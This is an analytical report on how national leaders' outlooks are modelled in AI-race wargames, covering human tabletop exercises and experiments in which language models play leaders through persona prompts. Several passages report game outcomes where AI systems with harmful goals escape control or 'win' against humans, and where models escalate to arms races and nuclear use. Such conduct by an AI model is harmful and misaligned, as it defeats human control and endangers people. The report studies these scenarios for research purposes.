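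In this report's terms, the American players began as internationalists, and China's player was a hawk who behaved in public like a pragmatist. The players brought these outlooks to the game themselves. China's player had played before and expected people from an AI safety programme to be kind and to want a happy ending. The player asked to play China to outmanoeuvre them, partly to teach them a lesson about trusting ruthless actors. One of the American players wondered afterwards whether they had modelled a real administration or played an altruist who had somehow got into government.

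The rules also influenced every leader. One team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams could not all win together, so the scoring system worked against an internationalist. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this raises every player's enmity, because a rival's success means defeat. The same American player realised that another team's victory was better than a catastrophe, but did not act on this because the game was meant to be competitive.

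Small mistakes also had large effects. China's player redrafted an agreement and left out a promise not to hack and to give up a point of cyber power. The American player, under time pressure, signed it without noticing. Alphabet's player wanted to pursue AGI in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. If the player had understood, China might not have attacked when it did, and a reader could have drawn a very different lesson about hawks.

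### What facilitators remember from 43 games

In 2024, the game's developers published a study based on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. It reports patterns that recur with different players. According to Axios's summary of the findings, the technology firms usually end up racing each other, and they emphasise safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead from deploying a transformative system. International agreements are often reached but can be hard to sustain. Cybersecurity is often important, and unexpected crises can change the course of a game.

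Firms' neglect of safety is a problem for any game that gives a president a single safety setting. A president may sincerely want half the national effort to go into safety while companies spend a tenth of that. An inspection treaty that covers only government laboratories would then miss most of the danger, and a rival might see the gap between what the president promised and what the companies did as deceit.

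Intelligence Rising also adds to the formal models by letting a government that is behind attack the leader's laboratories. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard with high enmity instead gambles on technology it barely understands. The two responses need different precautions, because a safer design would reduce the danger from a gamble but would do nothing to protect a data centre from missiles.

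In the smaller set of structured games that Avin and colleagues describe, cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily if they were already inclined to cooperate, started early, or faced a common threat such as a major accident. Yet in almost all games they kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. These results hint that a cooperative disposition makes a treaty more likely but does little to reduce players' desire for new technology.

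All these patterns depend on the facilitators' impressions. Words such as "generally" and "often" leave open whether something happened in 25 games or 40, and people remember a nuclear exchange better than a compromise. The developers also changed the game over the years, while players' ideas about AI changed with the news. Axios reports that the developers have grown more concerned about military action by lagging governments. They may have learned something real about the race, but changes in the rules or the players could also explain the shift.

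### A new president in the middle of a race

Gruetzemacher says that who holds power in Washington tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game. He told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions "are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". He was also commenting on that year's real change of administration, which he thought looked bad for responsible AI development. He added that a government can still prioritize safety when it includes safety in a broad definition of national security.

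This is the most direct claim about leaders to come out of Intelligence Rising, but it is an impression from an interview. A change of president could matter because the new president has a different outlook, or because any handover may disrupt agreements that depended on personal trust. The United States also starts with great influence over AI, so a change of policy there may have more effect than the same change elsewhere. A designer could separate these explanations by stopping a game at an American election and giving three new groups the same treaties, technologies and grievances. One group would continue under the old president, another under a new president with the same outlook, and the third under a hawk.

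The brief for the new president would need to say how the president feels about AI safety. If it says only that the president is "tough on China", players will have to guess the president's attitude to safety, and many will probably guess that the president opposes it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, started a government planning process for the arrival of AGI. Officials played American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room, though the details are secret. Sullivan told TIME that he saw no contradiction between AI safety and a vigorous effort to win the race, because the race is not worth winning if the AI works against its makers. A president who took that view would be close to the safety-minded hawk of the Richardson example.

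### A worried leader in Washington or Beijing

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise that begins shortly before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One player controls the AI systems and draws the systems' goals at random from a set that includes harmful goals, harmless ones and mixtures. The other players play governments, laboratories and the AI safety community. In two variants, the designers made one national leader much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than they expect that leader to be in reality.

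The first variant gave this outlook to the American executive, who led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The second gave it to China, whose leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players were supposed to act as their real counterparts probably would. One participant played both variants. With a worried American leader, the countries agreed to pause and the humans won easily, but with worried Chinese leaders, the AI systems won easily.

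The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more allies, so China would accept almost any American deal that gave it a share of the future. China had little to offer the United States when the United States was ahead and did not fear losing control of AI. China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

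Some invented figures illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose that the winner of a race gets a prize worth 100, the United States has an 80% chance of coming first, and there is a 10% chance that the AI escapes control and leaves both countries with nothing. Racing is then worth 72 to the United States and 18 to China. A treaty that removed the danger and split the prize equally would give each country 50, so China would gain from signing and the United States would lose. An American president would accept an equal split only if they put the danger above 37.5%. A worried American president can therefore offer terms that China already prefers to a race, but a Chinese leader with the same worry would first have to convince the American president of the danger.

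With these figures, China could still get a treaty by offering the United States a little more than 72 and keeping nearly 28 for itself. The Chinese leaders in the exercise had ruled this out because they would not accept American dominance. Their fear of AI made them internationalist on safety and pushed them towards a deal, but they were too hawkish on power to concede that much to a rival they feared.

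These two variants come closer to testing leader type than anything in Intelligence Rising, because the designers moved roughly the same outlook from one country to the other. But they are only two games, and if humans won half of all such games regardless of which leader was worried, a win in the first and a loss in the second would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The Chinese leader also had only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of the organisers thought China could have played more aggressively. Another group might have got a deal by starting sooner.

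Worry and competence also went together in both variants. A worried leader who negotiates badly might do no better than a calm one, and a competent leader who isn't worried might win the race instead of pausing it. The designers would need to vary the two traits separately to find out which mattered. The Richardson example has the same problem, because threat perception and grievance rose together.

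### Beliefs about timing and the decision to attack

RAND uses Breakwater, its game about attacks on a rival's AI programme, to study how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect leaders' strategy and tolerance of risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's account of the early plays, published in April 2026, contains initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too soon to treat them as established effects of leaders' beliefs.

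A calculation shows why timing could matter. Suppose a leader is considering a strike that would disrupt the rival's programme for a year. If AGI arrives during that year, the strike cuts the rival's chance of getting it first from 70% to 30%. The leader counts a rival victory as a loss of 100 and the strike, including the risk of war, as a loss of 12. The expected benefit of the strike is 40 times the chance that AGI arrives within the year, so the strike is worthwhile only if that chance is above 30%. A leader who thinks AGI is further off can wait and reconsider next year.

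A leader who minds a rival's victory half as much as a hawk does will strike only if the chance of that victory is above 60%. A hawk who puts the chance at 20% will hold back, while the milder leader will attack if they put it at 70%. Someone who saw only these decisions would mistake each leader for the other.

The result also depends on how well the strike works. If the strike cut the rival's chance only from 70% to 60%, even the hawk would gain nothing by attacking, no matter how close AGI was. A game will therefore exaggerate the effect of beliefs about timing if it makes sabotage reliable, and hide that effect completely if it makes sabotage useless.

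The online game of Intelligence Rising ended in an attack of this kind, and the motive was hard to identify because fear of AGI and hostility to the United States were both reasons for China to attack on the same turn. China had tolerated other companies' research for years and attacked Alphabet only when AGI appeared to be close, so timing seems to have mattered. China's player said afterwards that the attack also served to weaken the United States, and that Alphabet's breach gave it a respectable excuse.

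A designer could test how the expected arrival of AGI affects players' decisions by giving them a confidential estimate of the date and changing only that estimate, not the president's brief, between sessions. Players would also need to write down how likely they thought the rival was to attack first, because a leader who believes AGI is near may expect the rival to believe it too. Without those answers, the designer could not tell whether a player attacked out of fear of being attacked or to win the race.

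RAND's Tsunami adds the strains that AGI puts on a leader's own society, so the leader has to worry about jobs, the armed forces and public opinion as well as the rival. These concerns can lead leaders to act differently from what their diplomatic posture suggests. A president who wants a treaty might delay it because workers are protesting against automation, and a hawk might seek calm abroad to deal with a crisis at home. Both would look like pragmatists in a game that records only moves towards other states.

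### Advisers without a president

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which use a platform called Infinite Potential, include no leader types. RAND explains that the players act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials of the US National Security Council, and recommend a response to a crisis. In the scenarios Predd and colleagues describe, the crisis is also a sign that a transformative AI future is approaching. The president does not appear in the exercises and has no particular outlook.

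This shows what a group of officials might recommend before a president's preferences influence them. Real advisers usually know whom they are advising. A committee that serves a hawk may leave out an offer of joint inspections because it expects a refusal, and one that serves an internationalist may leave out a cyberattack for the same reason. The president's type would then affect the outcome before the president made any decision.

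Players' beliefs still matter in this format. In four runs of one scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the response players preferred depended on who they believed was behind an attack. Officials who already distrust China may see a Chinese operation in evidence that others would attribute to criminals or to an AI system acting on its own, and only the first interpretation points towards retaliation against Beijing.

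The exercises could easily include leader types. The simulated National Security Advisor who leads the discussion could begin by telling one committee that the president wants to preserve an agreement with China, and another that the president regards the agreement as a trap. If the scenario and evidence stayed the same, the designers could compare what the two committees recommend and what they never discuss. They would have to repeat each version with several groups, because one forceful player can change what a committee recommends.

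Girven describes the series as a growing body of evidence on how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty, and says RAND intends to turn its findings across scenarios into practical recommendations. Having no fixed president makes it easier to study how officials argue and what they overlook, since players don't spend the session guessing what one person wants. But it makes the games less suited to studying how much a hawkish president would change American policy, because they leave out the person most important to that question.

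### Who plays, who decides and how many games it takes

The people who choose to play these games are often already interested in AI. TIME describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. In a later turn, with human-level AI within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and it wiped out humanity.

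Players who know the dangers and still neglect safety are better evidence of competitive pressure than players who have never heard of them. But they may also have gambled because it was a game, so their choices don't prove that real leaders would neglect safety too. An American player in the online session found it unnerving how readily they had given up cooperation for a slim chance of winning, and a president with a real country to lose might be slower to do so. Former officials may be closer to a real president in this respect than technology enthusiasts, though they have their own habits, including a familiarity with arms control that a newly elected populist might not share.

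The facilitator has even more influence than the players. In Paris, the moderator told the American team that its export ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. According to TIME, the researchers behind the game expect powerful AI within a few years, think it very likely to be dangerous, and built both views into the rules. Avin and colleagues chose a rapid timeline partly to make their game more dramatic, and they point out this bias in every debrief.

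The Paris game is therefore some evidence that leaders might neglect safety, but no evidence about how dangerous that would be. If a team spends nothing on safety, its players have chosen to do so under pressure, but the rules and the facilitator determine whether that leads to extinction. The designers' views also influence the players' choices, because players who have heard that the first AGI brings overwhelming power have a strong reason to race.

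*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, requires that a valid game follow its design and be reported honestly and completely. It warns that every phase of a wargame, from the first contact between sponsor and designers, is vulnerable to deception, which is sometimes well-intentioned. A milder version of this problem can arise without dishonesty. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hopes players leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A facilitator with that aim may favour a disastrous outcome when a ruling could go either way.

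Designers could reduce this problem by recording each ruling and the reason for it, and by having a second facilitator with different views rule on the same moves. Publishing the full rules would also help. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether a treaty failed because of the leaders or because the game rewarded breaking it so heavily. When the players of the online game described it, readers asked for the complete rules, but the developers shared only introductory slides because many rules were still changing.

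Designers reply to many of these objections that such games help people find possibilities, not estimate probabilities. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong says that a good game makes players ask what has just happened and leads them to insights they had not considered. An opponent can raise some possibilities that a player would not think of alone. Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them.

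This reply works well for discoveries. The online game showed how a government could wreck its own treaty by ignoring a little cheating at a national company and then finding that the company had cheated far more. Officials can judge for themselves whether that sequence is plausible and write a treaty that guards against it, even though the players were unusual and it happened only once.

The reply does not defend claims about frequency, such as that races "generally" emerge, or about cause, such as that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in Washington. Some of the designers also hope the games will do more than show what is possible. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. That is a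 good reason to prefer role play to speculation, but researchers could check those predictions against what the parties did, whereas nobody yet knows how a race to AGI ends.

The number of games a designer needs depends on the kind of claim they want to make, but even a search for possibilities benefits from repetition. If a surprising event has a 5% chance of occurring in any one game, the chance of seeing it at least once is 19% in four games and 89% in 43.

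Comparing two types of leader takes far more games. Suppose a hawkish president leads to war in 70% of games and a pragmatic one in 50%. A designer would need about 93 games with each president, or 186 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Intelligence Rising, which ran 43 games in four years, would take about 17 years to run that many. Language models can play them far more quickly, which is much of their appeal as substitutes for human players.

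## Simulations played by language models: leaders as written personas

When a language model plays a leader, a few sentences in the persona prompt usually define the leader's type. Most experiments that vary these sentences simulate military crises rather than AI races, so their results apply only indirectly to a race for AGI.

### What the model receives on each turn

On every turn, a program sends the model a text that contains the persona and usually describes the situation, the permitted actions and the moves so far. The model replies with a decision, and a program, a person or another model determines what happens next.

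A written persona may describe a leader or a whole country. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) gives each leader in a border dispute a one-sentence persona. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) simulates past wars using country profiles, with sections on leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policy and public morale. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses simplified types of state, such as "revisionist" and "status-quo" powers, rather than individual leaders.

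Many designers offer a fixed menu of actions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the American player's options in a Taiwan crisis include cutting semiconductor exports to China by 10%, by 50% or completely. A menu makes runs easy to compare, but an internationalist can't propose joint inspections if the menu doesn't include them. Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, uses an open question about what the leader does in response, so the model can answer with any plan.

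A simulated leader can judge a rival's past conduct only from the record it is given. WarAgent keeps a running list of wars, alliances and treaties, but it passes on other countries' messages only from the previous round, because long conversations can overwhelm the model. Leaders therefore stop seeing an informal promise after one round. This would handicap a pragmatist more than a hawk, since a pragmatist needs to compare what a rival promised with what it did.

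In Snow Globe, a language model also moderates the game, combining the leaders' plans into a story of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen also instruct it to include unexpected consequences. WarAgent gives each country a second model, called a secretary, which checks that the country's moves are permitted and make sense. If the two models still disagree after four exchanges, the secretary changes the move, so the country's final decision may differ from the one its first model proposed.

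### Two briefs for an AI race

Two invented briefs show how little text separates a hawk from an internationalist:

- **Hawk:** "The rival means to dominate us. Sign nothing that slows us down, and skip safety tests that cost time."
- **Internationalist:** "The rival fears an accident as much as we do. Seek joint inspections, and finish every safety test even if we lose our lead."

Each brief sets threat perception, diplomatic posture and safety investment together, so comparing the two briefs can't separate the effects of these three settings, the same problem as in the Richardson example. Writing the three instructions as separate sentences lets the designer change one at a time.

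A shorter brief, such as "You are a hawkish president", doesn't specify the president's attitude to safety, so the model has to fill it in, just as a human player told to be "tough on China" has to guess it. One way to detect whether the model links hawkishness to safety is to change only what the brief says about the rival and see whether spending on safety changes too.

A comparison also needs a control, because adding any sentence to a prompt may change the answers. The race experiments in *Humans Are More Diverse* included a neutral description of the same length as the personas.

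### Early experiments

The first studies to vary personas used models that are now several generations old. Their designs are still useful, but their figures are not a guide to how current models behave.

Hogan and Brennen's border dispute is between Azuristan and Crimsonia, two fictional countries in Central Asia that both want the same province. Azuristan's "dove" leader has the goal of avoiding war at all costs and preserving the country's sovereignty if possible. Its "hawk" leader aims to preserve sovereignty even if that requires starting a war. Crimsonia's dove also puts avoiding war first and would like to unify the Crimsonian people if possible, while its hawk aims to unify them even if that requires starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran three pairings 20 times each, with a single move covering one year:

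| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one conflict and four could easily be chance, but the difference between four and 14 is very unlikely to be. The larger difference might mean that hawks are most dangerous in pairs, as in the Richardson example. It might also mean that a hawk in Azuristan is just as dangerous against a dove, because only Azuristan's persona changes between the last two rows. Testing the missing fourth pairing, a hawk in Azuristan and a dove in Crimsonia, would help to settle this.

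Hogan and Brennen advise against putting much weight on the exact frequencies. The briefs also nearly state the result, since a hawk's instructions explicitly allow it to start a war. The experiment shows that the instructions affected the story, but it doesn't show how a hawkish leader would behave.

WarAgent has a similar limitation. Hua and colleagues compared default instructions with an aggressive version, which encouraged countries to consider moves such as declaring war, and a conservative version, which urged caution. They ran the aggressive and conservative versions three times each, for ten rounds each time. Countries declared war in the first round under the aggressive instructions and after several rounds under the default ones. Under the conservative instructions, countries made only alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements.

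Every country received the same instructions, so an aggressive country never met a conservative one. Hua and colleagues also left the leadership section of the profiles out of their tests because they considered leadership too variable and hard to quantify. Their result therefore concerns a uniformly aggressive or conservative international system more than the effect of one leader.

The experiments also varied military strength, which should matter to any leader with a realistic sense of threat. The German Empire still entered the war at roughly the same time when it had about a third of its usual soldiers and ships. Tripling France's forces did not make it more willing to declare war. There were only a few runs, but they suggest that the models responded more to words about aggression than to the balance of forces. In a simulated AI race, a model with this weakness might play a hawk convincingly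 while ignoring how much computing power the rival has.

The trigger for the crisis also affected whether war broke out. The simulations always led to a world war after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. With GPT-4, war broke out in two of three runs after a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia, and in one of three after a naval incident between Britain and Germany. When the prompt reported only that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened, all the countries still mobilised their armies within five rounds, but none went to war. A designer who tests a persona in only one crisis may therefore attribute an effect of the crisis to the leader.

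### Pacifists and sociopaths

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, reached a very different result. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played American officials advising the president. The game begins with a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. By the second move, an American AI weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Each team can choose from 21 actions across the two moves.

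GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each game, a single model received descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and then gave the team's choices. Each version of the experiment had 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

Changing the players' ages, genders and professional backgrounds made no statistically significant difference. Lamparth and colleagues then described everyone on a team as either "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", and still found no significant difference in either move for any model.

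The study could have missed a small effect. With 80 games for each description, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to about 71% in how often teams choose a given action. But it would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the one between two doves and two hawks in Snow Globe.

The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when told to reach agreement through discussion. This may matter less than it seems for teams with extreme personas, since six pacifists have little reason to argue. But six pacifists and six sociopaths also made much the same choices, which is a more serious failure.

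Payne describes this result as a failure to represent differences between opponents, but the descriptions applied to the American team. All three models did change their choices depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo. They responded to the rival's attitude but ignored their own, which is almost the reverse of how a committed hawk would behave.

Lamparth and colleagues also measured how consistent teams were. Expert teams acted aggressively in the second move 94% of the time if they had been aggressive in the first, and 65% of the time if they had been conciliatory. The figures for GPT-4o were 100% and 86%. The first move was therefore a better predictor of the second for expert teams than for GPT-4o, although the 65% is uncertain by around 14 percentage points. GPT-4 was closer to the experts, at 99% and 73%.

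### Do personas change decisions or only words?

Hogan and Brennen presented their experiment as evidence against Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion. The two studies can both be right, because they changed different things. A Snow Globe persona states what a head of government wants and whether that leader would accept war to get it. Lamparth and colleagues described the temperament of advisers who also had orders from the president to protect American lives first, then limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Those orders could outweigh temperament in a model's decisions.

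The studies also measured different things. Lamparth and colleagues counted choices from a list. In Snow Globe, the moderator turns the leaders' plans into a story, and a belligerently worded plan may lead it to write about a war even if the orders match those in a calmer plan. So Snow Globe can't fully separate a change in decisions from a change in language. A designer could test for this effect by reducing each plan to a plain list of orders before the moderator sees it.

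Experiments with fixed actions avoid this problem. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, personas had large effects on the choices themselves, and because a program calculated the results, the tone of the models' answers could not affect them.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether a persona can outweigh the payoffs. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 41 of these, the green choice was the best response for each player if the others also made it. In the other 12, the same was true of the harmful choice. The experiment varied whether the players had personas and whether they saw the full table of payoffs.

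With personas, the players almost never settled on the harmful outcome, even when they could see a payoff table that favoured it. Without personas, two Qwen models reached that outcome in 65% to 90% of cases when shown the table. Removing the personas without showing the table was not enough to cause this shift in any model. Llama-8B's behaviour hardly changed under any condition, so the effect of a persona depends on the model.

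These percentages can exaggerate how much each player's behaviour changes, because an outcome counts only if all four players choose the matching action. In scenarios that favoured the green outcome, Qwen-32B reached equilibrium 96% of the time under one condition and 17% of the time under another, which had visible payoffs and no personas. If the players chose independently and were equally likely to choose green, each would have done so about 99% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second.

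The result suggests that a simulation of an AI race that gives the model both a persona and a payoff table may test only the persona. A hawk might accelerate even when the table makes restraint the better choice. The designer could check this by changing the payoffs and keeping the persona the same. If the hawk's moves stay the same across a wide range of payoffs, the numbers chosen for enmity or shared danger are having no effect.

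Later experience with Snow Globe is more mixed than the original experiment's results. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that personas can significantly change the course of a game. Some of the personas imitated historical foreign leaders, using public information about their politics and style from sources such as Wikipedia. The article gives no frequencies for these games, and it is not independent confirmation because Hogan is an author of both Snow Globe papers.

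In a trial session, the small model Mistral 7B often favoured negotiation even when this contradicted its persona. GPT-3.5 did so less often. Assistants tailored to individual participants also behaved surprisingly alike. Brennan and colleagues suspect that both their survey of participants' preferences and the way they built the personas needed improvement.

In the main game, in April 2025, six people worked with assistants that ran on GPT-4o. They could choose from six personas, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive one. The personas answered in distinctive ways, but this is weak evidence about decisions, because the assistants only advised the people who made them. Some players also asked questions that suited the persona, such as asking the Aggressor for military options.

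On balance, the evidence suggests that personas can change decisions. Lamparth and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about descriptions of temperament, especially when one older model speaks for a whole team, but it does not show that models generally ignore their roles. A brief seems to work best when it states a goal that bears directly on the available choices. Designers could also turn the description into explicit rules before play begins, so that they can see in advance what "hawkish" means. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) examines one such method, which uses a personality questionnaire to derive rules for a game of world conquest.

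### Changing a leader without changing the persona

A simulated leader may become more or less aggressive even when its written persona stays the same. Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a wargame in which a version of Mistral 7B played all eight countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, with escalation scores ranging from −2 for moves such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

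Elbaum and Panter tried short additions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One summarised research on escalation. Two others asked the model to write down private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its objectives against the risks or about ways to de-escalate. They also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Each version ran ten times:

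| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Private thoughts on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Making the model write about de-escalation cut the score by more than half, while telling it about the dangers of escalation had little effect. Designers often ask simulated leaders for their private reasoning to understand their choices, but these results suggest that the wording of the request can change those choices. For example, a model playing a hawk may stop acting hawkishly if it has to write about de-escalation before every move.

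Temperature is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the text. If one research team runs its hawks at 1.0 and another runs them at 0.01, the second team may conclude that hawks are fairly restrained. Lower temperature also made the runs more alike, which could give a false impression of certainty about how a type of leader behaves.

Elbaum and Panter tested one small model and chose it partly because they expected it to escalate quickly. Brennan and colleagues found that a Mistral 7B model leaned towards diplomacy, so a model's behaviour in one game is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. The scores also don't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a leader who gave in to every demand would score very well, even though no pragmatist would accept those terms.

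### A weighted model of Russia

NSI, a George Mason University institute, tried to represent a state in more detail in its Arctic wargame. In November 2025, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

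The prompt gave numerical weights to the parts of the Russian state, with the largest for Putin's regime. It subtracted a penalty for escalation, based on the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The weights could change during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's did if diplomatic criticism grew.

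ChatGPT combined military, economic and diplomatic pressure in ways that the attachés recognised. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. It also began underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves divided the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public.

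The experts who reviewed the game found this Russia too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never used personal contact between heads of state to apply pressure, and never reacted out of proportion. It also lacked a hawk's high threat perception. It showed little of the deep suspicion, which the experts consider central to Russian policy, that makes even a well-meant Western action look hostile.

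NSI offers two explanations: the penalty rewarded caution, and language models tend to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers because of the texts they learn from. A single game can't separate them, but rerunning it without the penalty would help. NSI also points out that the prompt described institutions rather than a person. It put Putin's regime first but didn't describe how Putin makes decisions or how much risk he accepts.

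The changes in weight were too small to matter much. If the defence ministry starts with a weight of 0.2 out of a total of 1, adding 0.1 raises its share from 20% to 27%. An unmodified chatbot also receives these numbers as text and may not do the arithmetic at all. Participants noticed that Russia kept up steady pressure almost regardless of what NATO did, so the weights did not produce a pragmatist either.

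NSI recommends a separate profile for the leader, with personal triggers and much larger shifts in behaviour. Humiliation could make the leader much more willing to take risks, and a decisive show of force could make the leader pull back. In an AI race, a hawk might respond calmly to small advances and then abandon all safety testing when the rival announces a breakthrough. Richardson's equations cannot represent this kind of leader, because they make each side's response grow in proportion to its rival's effort.

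Making the simulated leader more volatile does not necessarily make him more accurate, because the reviewers compared the simulation with their own understanding of Russia, and nobody knows what the Kremlin would have done in this crisis. If a designer adds threats and outbursts until experts are satisfied, the result represents the experts' picture of Putin. That may be good enough for training officials, but it would be circular to use the game as evidence that the picture is right.

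### From military crises to an AI race

The methods used in these studies apply to AI races better than their results do. A designer of a simulated AI race also has to choose the wording of the brief, the temperature, the menu of actions and the rule that decides outcomes, and any of these can affect how a leader seems to behave. But the frequency of war in a simulated border dispute can't be used to predict how often two hawks would cut safety testing. A leader's willingness to use force also doesn't show how much that leader would spend on making AI safe, because none of the military simulations gives leaders a safety budget.

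The nearest equivalent is the AI weapon in Lamparth and colleagues' game. They varied its accuracy and the crew's training, but neither significantly affected the experts' choices, and only GPT-3.5 responded to the crew's training. This suggests that players under military pressure may pay little attention to information about an AI system's reliability. Leaders in an AI race might take such information more seriously, because an AGI that nobody can control is much more dangerous than a weapon that misfires at sea.

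Hogan and Brennen's leaders made only one move, which is enough to start a war but not to show a race building up. A simulated AI race needs many turns. It also needs a record of past moves that shows each leader what the rival has promised, built and hidden, because a pragmatist needs that information to respond to the rival.

Accidents are a particular problem if a language model decides the outcome. A moderator told to include unexpected consequences might produce an AI disaster in nearly every run, or never, depending on the kind of story the model tends to write. The hawk would then look reckless or wise because of that tendency. With a fixed rule, such as the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model that links the chance of disaster to the winner's safety level, the designer could attribute differences between runs to the leaders.

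## What a language model brings to the leader it plays

Even when the rule for accidents is fixed, the choice of language model can act as a hidden leader type, as in the experiments on races between companies. A simulated president may escalate because of the brief, the scenario, or a tendency that the model shows under any brief.

### Separating the model from the leader

Suppose a designer has two models, P and Q, and two briefs. These invented figures show how often each combination accelerates:

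| | Hawk brief | Internationalist brief |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 40% |
| Model Q | 50% | 10% |

If P plays the hawk and Q the internationalist, the hawk accelerates 70 percentage points more often, and outlook seems to have a large effect. If the models swap parts, the gap is only 10 points, and outlook seems to matter little. Running all four combinations, which statisticians call crossing, separates the effect of the brief from the effect of the model. The hawk brief adds 40 points with either model, and P accelerates 30 points more often than Q under either brief.

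Crossing can also show that a brief's effect depends on the model. If Q accelerated in only 15% of its turns as a hawk, the brief would add 40 percentage points for P and 5 for Q. The average of 22.5 would describe neither model, so the designer would have to report the two effects separately.

The scenario also needs to vary. Three models and three leader types make nine versions of a leader, which gives 81 pairings if the two countries differ. With two scenarios and 20 runs of each, that is 3,240 games. A designer who always has the same model play both countries needs only 1,080, but will not learn how games between different models turn out.

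### Arms races and country names

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) gave an early warning about models' own tendencies. It tested five models in a wargame with eight countries. All five escalated unpredictably and tended to develop arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old. One model also played all eight countries in each run, so the results show how a model reacts to copies of itself. A model that matches every build-up could produce an arms race in that setting but not against a restrained rival.

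A country's name can affect how aggressively a model acts on its behalf. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests what models recommend a country do in a crisis. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In a simulated AI race, an American president could therefore look more hawkish than a Chinese one even if their briefs were identical. Swapping only the country names would reveal this bias.

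### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

Payne's tournament, published as a preprint in February 2026, comes closer to a crossed design. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The setting draws on the early Cold War, and the two leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev:

| | President Alpha | Premier Beta |
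|---|---|---|
| Character | Cautious, intellectual, concerned with image | Unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic |
| Risk tolerance | Moderate | High |
| Main concerns | Credibility, avoiding war, unity of allies | Prestige, ideology, personal legacy |
| Nuclear warheads | 1,944 | 347 |
| Army divisions | 16 | 140 |
| Part in the crisis | Aggressor | Defender |

On each turn, each model assesses the situation, forecasts its rival's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. There are 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scores these from −95 to 1,000, with all-out conventional war at 100 and the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon at 450, but the models see only a verbal description of each option.

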